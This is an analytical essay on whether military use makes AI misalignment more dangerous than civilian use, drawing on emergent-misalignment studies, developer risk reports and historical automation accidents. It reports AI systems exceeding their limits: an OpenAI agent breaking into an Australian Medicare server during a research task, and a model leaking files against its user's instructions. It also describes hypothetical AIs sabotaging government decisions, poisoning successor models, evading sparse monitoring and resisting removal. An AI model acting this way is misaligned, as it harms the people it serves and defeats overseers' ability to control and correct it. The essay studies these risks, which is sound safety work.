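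Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support the persona account in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They traced the relevant features in four models back to a sample of a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single features in previously aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) instead propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. In their experiments, models trained this way gave more extreme and less consistent answers when they played assigned roles.

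In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model adopts an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The more similar the question, the worse the answer after fine-tuning. Distance from the training data and "evilness" had an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that was only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern. Training data written as requests for advice also caused significantly more misalignment than the same content written as code.

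In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) attribute the effect mainly to too much training. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task, so stopping early avoided it while preserving an average of 93% of what the model had learned. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which have 671 billion and 235 billion parameters (weights). No model below 200 billion showed it consistently. The two-in-12 result is therefore less reassuring for armed forces, since they want the most capable models and these tend to be large.

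Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and accidentally makes it deceptive. The example is hypothetical, since their experiments used insecure code and medical data, and Betley and colleagues' control on refusals is evidence against it. Researchers also dispute whether stopping training early would help. Betley and colleagues did not think it would work as a simple remedy, based on results from a smaller Qwen model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally grew as a model fitted its training data more closely, and that changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the task equally well with much less misalignment.

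These explanations have different implications for a military developer. If implied intent is the cause, the developer should make sure the training examples show an honest assistant carrying out legitimate instructions. If overtraining is the cause, the developer can test the model at intervals during training and stop in time. If the effect depends on similarity to the training data, the worst behaviour will appear in the military tasks themselves, where it can do the most damage.

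### Whether the usual safety tests would notice

A model may behave well in ordinary safety tests and badly in situations that resemble its fine-tuning data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

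They also repeated the experiment in which users request insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 again appeared aligned on the standard questions. When the researchers reworded those questions to resemble the training data, including a note that the request was for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Even when insecure-code training was followed by 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o looked aligned in standard tests but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

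In the earlier formula, fine-tuning of this kind raises the chance of a harmful course in some situations and barely changes it in others. A military version would spend most of its time in situations that resemble its military training, so a low average rate of harmful courses on civilian tests could be misleading.

Anthropic's assurance that Claude Gov underwent the same safety testing as other Claude models is therefore useful but incomplete. Those tests could detect a general deterioration but could miss a change that appears only with classified documents or military orders, unless the test prompts contain such material. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Claude Gov has this problem, but using the same tests does not rule it out. CNAS similarly concludes from the sleeper-agent experiments that a buyer needs to know what happened during training as well as how the finished model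 performs.

### An experiment on surveillance and autonomy

A small experiment from March 2026 came closer to the military case. It tested whether training a model for purposes such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons would cause emergent misalignment. The researchers ran it after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using Claude for those two purposes, and described it as a proof of concept.

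The researchers created three datasets, each with 3,000 user questions and bad answers. Two encouraged people to disregard privacy, one weakly and the other strongly. The third encouraged rash autonomous action when the risks and rewards were unclear. A small model that no longer refused requests wrote the examples. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each dataset. This larger model came from a set that Tice, Radmard and colleagues built for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

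They repeatedly asked all four models, including the original, open questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment, coherence and similarity to the fine-tuning topic. An answer counted as emergently misaligned only if it was coherent, scored low on alignment, and had little to do with that topic. For example, a fantasy about tracking every human would not count for a model trained on privacy erosion. GPT-4o also scored harmful content, but that score did not affect the misalignment rate.

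| Training | Emergent misalignment | Alignment score (0–100) | Harmful content (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.25% | 74.1 | 4.8 |
| Weak privacy erosion | 0.25% | 79.0 | 3.3 |
| Strong privacy erosion | 11.25% | 55.0 | 14.4 |
| Autonomous activity | 0.00% | 74.3 | 4.2 |

Only the strong privacy dataset had a clear effect. The researchers were a little surprised that the other two did not, and thought more training examples might have changed this. They concluded that fine-tuning for mass surveillance could lead to emergent misalignment.

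The high rate may have little to do with surveillance. The privacy datasets consisted of bad advice, such as telling people not to enable two-factor authentication, and did not train the model to carry out surveillance for a government. Wang and colleagues found that many kinds of bad advice cause emergent misalignment. A comparison with a model trained on good privacy advice would have helped separate the effect of the bad answers from the effect of the topic.

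The zero for autonomous activity is even weaker evidence that training for autonomous weapons is safe, because the experiment did not test weapons. The researchers tested autonomy in general because they understood Anthropic's objection to be about the reliability of autonomous systems. They also guessed that training on weapons would add little misalignment, since the pretraining data already contain many stories about AI misusing weapons. They acknowledged that weapons might have produced a different result.

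The models were tiny by the standards of frontier AI, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that a null result in a 6.9-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about one with hundreds of billions. The number of answers also appears small. All four rates are multiples of 0.25%, which would fit 400 answers per model. If so, the base model's 0.25% comes from a single answer. Domingues and colleagues warn that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways. If the answers were roughly independent, the gap between 0.25% and 11.25% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact figure means little outside this experiment.

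### Three reasons to expect more misalignment in national security work

CNAS gives three reasons why misalignment may be more likely in national security settings than elsewhere: unfamiliar conditions, stories about rebellious military AI, and duties that conflict with the traits developers normally try to instil.

The unfamiliar conditions of war can reveal a flaw the model already has that ordinary use would not, as moving the coin did for the agent that had learned to go right. But military training could make war less unfamiliar to the model. A model trained on realistic exercises may behave more predictably in combat than a civilian model would. The benefit depends on the quality of those exercises, because Li and colleagues' results suggest that any bad lesson in them would most affect similar tasks. An opponent can also look for situations that the exercises left out, so military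 training can reduce the risk from unfamiliar conditions but not remove it.

The worry about stories has some experimental support. Tice and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the material about AI. They gave the models multiple-choice dilemmas in which the misaligned option offered an advantage such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on the normal mixture of internet text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%. Adding documents about AI behaving well in high-stakes situations lowered it to 9%.

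On dilemmas that the added documents did not cover, the bad stories made no difference, and the model still chose misaligned options 40% of the time. The good stories lowered that rate to 6%. After safety training and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose misaligned options 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the normal model. Developers can get most of this benefit by adding the documents in the last tenth of base-model training. A defence ministry could therefore try to counter stories about murderous military AI by adding stories about military AI that obeys lawful orders and accepts correction.

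These results do not establish CNAS's claim about military settings. Civilian models are trained on the same stories, so the stories alone cannot make a military model worse than a civilian one. They would matter for the comparison only if a headquarters or a weapon made the model draw on them more than an office does. Tice and colleagues did not compare those settings.

The conflict between duties is the most distinctively military of the three. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a military model may have to withhold information from users without clearance, deceive an enemy to protect an operation, and assist in the controlled use of force. CNAS says it must do so without those behaviours "bleeding into unauthorized ones". Keeping the civilian training unchanged is also risky. CNAS worries about models that blow the whistle inappropriately. In the simulated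 company, GPT-5.5 passed files to a lawyer against its user's instructions, and an agent that did the same with military secrets could expose an operation.

A model can keep a secret without lying by saying that it is unable to discuss the subject. This is a kind of refusal, so a good military model may need to refuse less in some cases and more in others. Deception is a harder case; *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) presents evidence that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. It builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to maths problems strengthened malicious traits. A military model trained on thousands of false messages might be at similar risk, especially if the examples did not make clear who was deceiving whom and why.

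Developers have begun to address these conflicts by writing specifications that rank the people a model should obey and limit what they may order. Military officers manage comparable conflicts, since they may plan an ambush but must still report truthfully to their commanders. The 7.1% rate in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that a model will reliably learn the same distinction just because its training examples say the harmful act is legitimate.

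### Authorised force and covert harm

Much of the disagreement about military training comes from treating all harmful acts as the same training signal. In the insecure-code data, the assistant harmed its own user and hid the harm. Suppose instead that an officer asks for a plan to destroy a bridge, and the model gives an accurate one that lets the officer see what the plan will do and whom it may endanger. Destroying a bridge is much more violent than inserting a security hole, but the model is honest with the officer. If Betley and colleagues' account is right, training on examples like this should be less likely to cause broad misalignment than training on the insecure code.

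The training data could also teach the model to respect limits, through examples in which it reports that a target is a hospital, asks for missing authorisation, or declines an unlawful order. A developer who wants a model that never refuses might remove every refusal from the data, including those of unlawful orders. The model may then lose some of the examples from which it could learn the difference between authorised and unauthorised force.

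Other military tasks look more like covert harm. A model might learn to hide errors from its own commanders because reports of success earned higher rewards. It might learn to deceive the public it is supposed to protect, or to assemble files on citizens without legal authority. It would learn from these examples to act against people whose interests it should serve. Whether the acts were legal also would not determine what the model learns, since a government can authorise an act in a secret document that never appears in the training data.

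Civilian developers can cause the same misalignment with training data that contains no violence. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The least popular answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, which still caused some. A model that a hospital fine-tunes on poor medical advice could thus be less trustworthy than one that an army trains on accurate and openly requested military plans.

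No experiment described here trained a frontier model on lawful uses of force and then checked whether it became more likely to deceive or disobey its operators. A useful experiment would train several copies of one large model in different ways. One copy would learn from authorised military tasks, including cases where it should object. Another would learn from the same tasks, but with examples in which it misleads its commander. A third would receive an equal amount of civilian training. The researchers would test every copy on both office work and military work, because a change that appeared only on military prompts would be the easiest to miss.

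## What a deployed model is able to reach

Training shapes what a model tends to do, but a model can act only through the software, data and machinery that people connect to it. A model with dangerous tendencies can do much less damage through a text box alone than through a command line on a military network. People who think military use adds risk rely mainly on this point, because armed forces can connect a model to weapons.

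### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues offer a framework for examining a model's access without first determining whether the model is misaligned. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would let a model escape control, and at what level, but an operator can decide today what to connect a model to. The framework therefore covers deployment context, affordances and permissions.

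The deployment context combines a use with a place, such as processing information in an intelligence agency. Affordances are the opportunities a model has to affect the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or a terminal where it can run code. Permissions are what its operators allow it to do with those affordances. For example, a model may be able to open a social media site and read posts but not be permitted to publish. If it is permitted to publish but can't open the site, the permission is useless until someone gives it access.

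Some permissions also weaken oversight. If a model may run any code on a machine, it can act without its user knowing, so in practice nobody oversees what it does. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a model only the affordances its task requires, considering every action each one would allow, and keeping permissions to the minimum, which computer security specialists call the principle of least privilege.

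They call a deployment context high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects and the surrounding systems are complex and leave little time to respond. They list military uses as high-stakes, along with critical infrastructure and AI research, but do not think a malfunction is necessarily more likely in these settings. In the formula for expected harm, the context mainly affects the size of the harm and the time people have to stop it, while affordances and permissions determine whether the model has enough access to cause it.

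Restricting access also makes a model less useful. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions. An army faces that strategic pressure if its opponent lets models act without waiting for approval. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future model might get around the restrictions on its own.

### Four military uses

A model used for intelligence analysis mostly reads. It may search intercepted messages, satellite images and agency reports, and it produces translations, summaries and assessments. An analyst can approve what goes into a briefing but cannot easily check what the model left out, because the analyst may never learn that an omitted document exists. The announcements about Claude Gov and about the models on US classified networks do not reveal which databases those models can search or whether they can change a record. An intelligence model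 with read-only access cannot fire a weapon, so it could cause harm only by affecting what people believe and then do.

Targeting support brings a model closer to weapons. A targeting system takes in images and other sensor data, marks possible targets, and may rank them or suggest which unit should strike. The best-known US example is Palantir's Maven, which now uses models from OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike.

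If a model can only read sensor data, its mistakes take effect only when an officer acts on them, but if it can also send orders over the network without approval, they may reach a weapon directly. It is unclear from public descriptions of Maven which kind of access the new models have. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, so they could not steer a drone that had lost its data link, but they could in principle send instructions to one that was still connected.

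In an offensive cyber operation, the model needs access to computers that belong to someone else. It has a command line, software for finding and exploiting weaknesses, and a connection to the target. A commander can approve the target and the start of the operation, but approving each command would lose most of the speed that makes an agent attractive. Governments disclose little about their own operations. In the clearest public example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

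That was misuse, because people directed the attack. But a misaligned agent in the same position would already have the tools to break into computers and would need very few approvals. It could also be hard to stop, because ending the agent's process would not remove software it had already installed on other people's machines, and its operators might not know where to look for it.

Nuclear command is the extreme case. Stix and colleagues think governments should refuse to give AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards. Nothing public suggests that any state has given a frontier model authority to launch them. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* had gone further, committing the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions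 critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision.

The word "informing" matters because nuclear command also includes early-warning sensors, communications and planning. A model that combined radar and satellite data into a warning would have no control over missiles, but it could make a false attack look real to a president with minutes to respond. A rule that only a person may authorise a launch would not prevent this. The concern would be the model's influence over the evidence, as it is in intelligence analysis.

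### How a developer assesses government use

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 treats influence of this kind as a separate danger. The report mainly covers sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. In the report's sense, a model commits sabotage when it uses powerful affordances inside an organisation, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. Anthropic describes eight pathways to such an outcome. Six involve its own use of the model, one involves other AI developers, and the last is "decision sabotage within major governments".

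In this last pathway, officials use a model so widely that it shapes the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers. The model then steers government actions in ways that expand what it can do or serve its other interests. Anthropic judges that this behaviour would be only moderately complex but extensive, because the model would have to choose what to show officials across many conversations without raising suspicion.

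Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking the risk is small, and rates each by strength:

- The model appears to have no consistent tendency to sabotage government decisions, which Anthropic rates as a strong mitigating factor. Since the pathway requires frequent misbehaviour in many contexts, Anthropic finds this largely sufficient to rule out the risk.
- Governments adopt new technology cautiously and would probably restrict the model more than Anthropic does. Anthropic rates this as moderate.
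- Officials would have a fairly good chance of noticing a model's visible reasoning or clumsy recommendations. Anthropic rates this as weak, since it has much less ability to monitor models at other organisations than at its own offices.

The strong factor depends on limited evidence about government settings. Anthropic's view that Claude's tendencies would not change much there is based on "a few very lightweight assessments". Anthropic also admits that it sees little of government use, which makes realistic testing harder, so it might miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates) planted by a foreign adversary. Military users have particular reason to worry, because their adversaries have a motive to plant one.

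The moderate factor can weaken without any change to the model. Anthropic was describing governments in general, including legislatures, and expected caution to prevent adoption that would give a model much influence. Three months later, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks. The announcement does not show that any model has great influence over commanders, but a risk assessment that relies on slow adoption needs updating as adoption speeds up.

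Anthropic, which has published the most detailed assessment of this danger of any developer, also ranks the sources of the remaining risk. It puts use inside frontier AI companies first and believes governments account for a large majority of the rest.

### AI agents that do AI research

The reply to the military-access argument is that some civilian models can already reach at least as much as a military model. Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues work, argues this in a paper on AI companies' use of their own models. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents inside the companies. The handoff would be complete when no person directs, performs, reviews or authorises the work. They report that the companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

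These agents write research code, generate and filter training data, and supply the reward signal in reinforcement learning. In the framework's terms, they have something like an employee's affordances and permissions. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

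Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the agents completed most of a task from a general request, while people supervised, corrected and approved the results. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take this figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. They are more cautious in their detailed account, where they write that people still set the general direction of research and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

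People review very little of the agents' activity. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, and people examine about 50 of those. The platform therefore produces some 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and reviewers read at most about one in a million. Researchers also notice problems while working with the agents, but at this scale an approval process could not depend on a person reading each transcript.

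Even when monitors work, an agent may have time to do damage. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

A research agent's access is unusual because it extends to future models. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences training so that its more capable successor is also misaligned, or sabotages the tests that would have revealed the problem. If the company then sold the successor, the flaw would reach hospitals, banks and armies at once, a much wider reach than any military translation tool has. A research agent may also work close to the model weights, which increases the risk of theft and escape.

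The cycle is still a hypothesis. In February, Anthropic doubted that a model could cause acute harm by poisoning data too subtly for anyone to detect, because ordinary training on clean data would tend to outweigh the effect. It also thought that filters and manual checks, even if limited, would catch most egregious attempts. These arguments apply to Claude Opus 4.6 and to Anthropic's procedures at the time. Anthropic considered serious harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight. The figures on handoff suggest that AI companies have since moved towards that situation.

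### Critical infrastructure

Civilian infrastructure can also give a model access to physical systems. Two of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues plotted involve AI in critical infrastructure, the same number as in military settings. One is a large-scale power cut. In the other, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical systems, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

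These events are imagined, and the equal count reflects what researchers have chosen to write about rather than relative risk. They do show that widespread physical harm does not require weapons. A model that can open and close switches on a utility's grid could do far more harm than one that can only draft the utility's maintenance reports, just as a model with access to a targeting system could do far more than one with access to a military archive. Whether the model could change settings without an engineer's approval would matter more than who owned the equipment.

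### The break-in at an Australian government server

A civilian agent can also reach systems that nobody meant it to access. In late September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during "internal training and evaluation". OpenAI's security team gave the most detailed first-hand description in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email alongside documents that the government later tabled in parliament.

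The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes Medicare statistics. According to OpenAI's email, the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without a private account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

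OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. A company spokesperson later said the model had accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). These are OpenAI's findings about its own model, though Services Australia confirmed that the vulnerability existed.

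The evidence therefore shows that an agent with an ordinary research task gained unauthorised access to a government server and ran instructions on it, but not that the agent wanted to harm Australia or that anyone lost control of the server for long. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs, and notified Services Australia on 10 September.

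In a milder case in New South Wales, a model queried a fire-history service in a way that "went beyond its intended use" and gathered summary statistics that the service did not publish. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Those totals cover different kinds of incidents, so they are not counts of break-ins like the one at Medicare.

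The Medicare case shows that the framework can be difficult to apply, because a list of the tools an operator has connected can understate what a capable agent can reach. OpenAI had given the agent a way to use websites, but a weakness in the server then let the agent run instructions there, an affordance that neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had intended it to have. Classified military networks are separate from the public internet, so a model confined to one would have lacked the connection that this agent used. On this measure, some military models have less reach than an ordinary civilian research agent.

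Civilian incidents could still have military consequences. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in Singapore's *Straits Times*, argues that the break-in raised for the first time the prospect of AI causing hostile actions without a political decision. The agent was looking for health statistics, so "hostile" is too strong. But a government that finds an intruder in its servers may not know what the intruder was looking for, and would probably react more strongly if the servers belonged to its armed forces.

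A review by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, supports part of this worry. It found that officials had good procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but that these were not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind. The department considered the immediate damage less significant than what the incident revealed about Australia's preparedness.

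### A worked comparison

This comparison isolates the effect of access, using only invented figures. It covers four deployments of the same model over one year. Each has a 1 in 100 chance that the model takes a harmful course and a 1 in 10 chance that people fail to stop it. If they fail, the harm is $1 billion in every case.

| Deployment | Chance that access suffices | Chance of serious harm | Expected harm |
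|---|---|---|---|
| Military translation tool | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | $100 |
| Public chatbot | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | $1,000 |
| Military cyber agent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Civilian AI-research agent | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 | $200,000 |

The two military deployments differ by a factor of 1,000, while the cyber agent and the civilian research agent differ only by a factor of two. Someone who knew only that a deployment was military could infer almost nothing about its place in the table. The order follows access because the example holds everything else constant, so the example illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. In practice, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would encounter many more unusual situations than a translation tool, which could make it more likely to act harmfully.

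The assumption of equal harm is the least fair to people who worry about military use. A model that controls weapons might kill many people in an hour, while people may have weeks to discover that a research agent has corrupted an experiment. The next table therefore adds an agent that directs weapons. The chance that it takes a harmful course of action is still 1 in 100, but the chance that people fail to stop it is 1 in 5 because events move faster. If they fail, the harm is $50 billion.

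| Deployment | Chance that access suffices | Chance that people fail to stop it | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons agent that can fire without approval | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | $50 billion | $10 million |
| Weapons agent that needs approval for each strike | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | $50 billion | $100,000 |
| Civilian AI-research agent, as before | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $200,000 |
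| Civilian AI-research agent whose sabotage spreads to later models | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | $50 billion | $10 million |

With permission to fire, the weapons agent is 50 times as dangerous as the original research agent. With an effective approval rule, it is only half as dangerous. The chance of a harmful course is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the weapons agent has the higher expected harm whenever:

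*access (weapons) × failure to stop (weapons) × harm (weapons) > access (research) × failure to stop (research) × harm (research)*

On these figures, weapons access matters most once the chance that it suffices rises above 1 in 500. An approval rule keeps the chance below that level only if the officers carefully examine what they approve. If they accept nearly every strike the model recommends, the actual chance rises from 1 in 1,000 back towards 1 in 10, even though the written permissions have not changed.

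The comparison also depends heavily on the estimate for civilian harm, as the last row shows. If a research agent could corrupt later models and cause $50 billion of damage, it would be just as dangerous as the weapons agent that fires without approval. Anyone who expects misalignment to pass from one generation of models to the next will therefore worry at least as much about AI companies as about armies. There is good reason to worry more about weapons if one doubts this and expects armies to let models use force with little human approval.

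## Accidents that need no misaligned goals

A malfunction can lead a model with access to weapons or a power grid to do serious harm even if it has no misaligned goals. Stix and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. When users asked what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. The string was so rare in the training data that the model had never learned to handle it, and nobody knew this until users stumbled on it.

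Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved alignment. To rule out loss of control of a capable system with wide access, its developers would have to show that it will never malfunction while in service. Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone could show this in advance, because many faults are unknown until they occur.

A small risk also adds up over many deployments. If each deployment has a chance *p* per year of a malfunction that causes loss of control, and there are *n* independent deployments, then:

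*chance of at least one in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each deployment had a 1 in 10,000 chance of malfunctioning (an invented figure), the chance of at least one malfunction in 10,000 deployments would be about 63%. But most malfunctions are harmless, and the chance per deployment falls if engineers learn from failures quickly enough. The argument therefore depends on how well organisations learn from failures, and the history of military automation gives some evidence on this.

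### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery was protecting the nearby air base but did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer converted time.

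The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting off the remaining digits lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, the error was about a third of a second:

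*100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks*

*3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds*

The radar looked for the missile only in a small area around its predicted position, and the clock error moved that area away from the missile.

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
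| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The 687-metre error in where the radar looked implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the error would be about 575 metres. Both exceed the shift of about 137 metres at which the Patriot could no longer track a Scud. The battery never launched an interceptor.

The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not others, so the computer was comparing accurate times with inaccurate ones. If the same error had affected every time measurement, most of it would have cancelled when the computer subtracted one time from another.

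The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours, but Army officials assumed that other users did not run their systems that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

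The crew could still control the Patriot but did not know that they needed to intervene, so this was not a loss of control. A rounding error could occur in any computer, but war made this one more dangerous because the system ran far longer than its designers intended and the correction was delivered late.

### The shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and fired at friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

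A UK Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but the training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

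In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about automation and recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control. The Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack. But in 2003 the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

Those numbers made it risky to trust the system. Suppose it recognised all nine missiles but mistook 1 in 1,000 friendly flights for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82% of its alarms would be false. A crew that had practised mainly against real attacks would have learned to trust the alarms far too much.

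### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows rapidly from the last, with little slack to stop a failure from spreading. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, although they may be rare.

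In Perrow's view, extra safety devices do not always help, because each one adds new ways for parts to interact. It is also hard for managers to give operators the freedom they need to respond to surprises in a complex system while keeping the strict central procedures that tight coupling calls for.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this pessimism. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres did dangerous, complicated work with remarkably few disasters. The group, which became known as the high-reliability school, attributed this to constant training, backup people and equipment, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let junior staff act on a problem. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

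Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses, even though the arsenal had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or war and so looked like a good case for the high-reliability school. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

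Safety measures could also create danger. In 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. One of its tasks was to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the early-warning radar there. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed into the base, the loss of both bomber and radar could have looked like a Soviet attack. He also found that secrecy and fear of blame often kept organisations from learning from such events.

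Sagan concluded that the evidence gave more support to Perrow. But someone did stop the aircraft at Volk Field, and a near miss can show either that a system is fragile or that its defences worked. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute with a good safety record, because it does not specify how often accidents should happen. For AI, its most useful implication is that the operator can change the coupling even when nobody fully understands the model. People may have only a minute to correct a mistake in an air defence system, far less time than a historian has to correct one in an archive.

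### A trading firm's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had a comparable accident on 1 August 2012, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission described in a 2013 order. A technician installing new code on Knight's eight servers had missed one. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated an old trading function, and that function was still present on the eighth server. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders that had already been filled.

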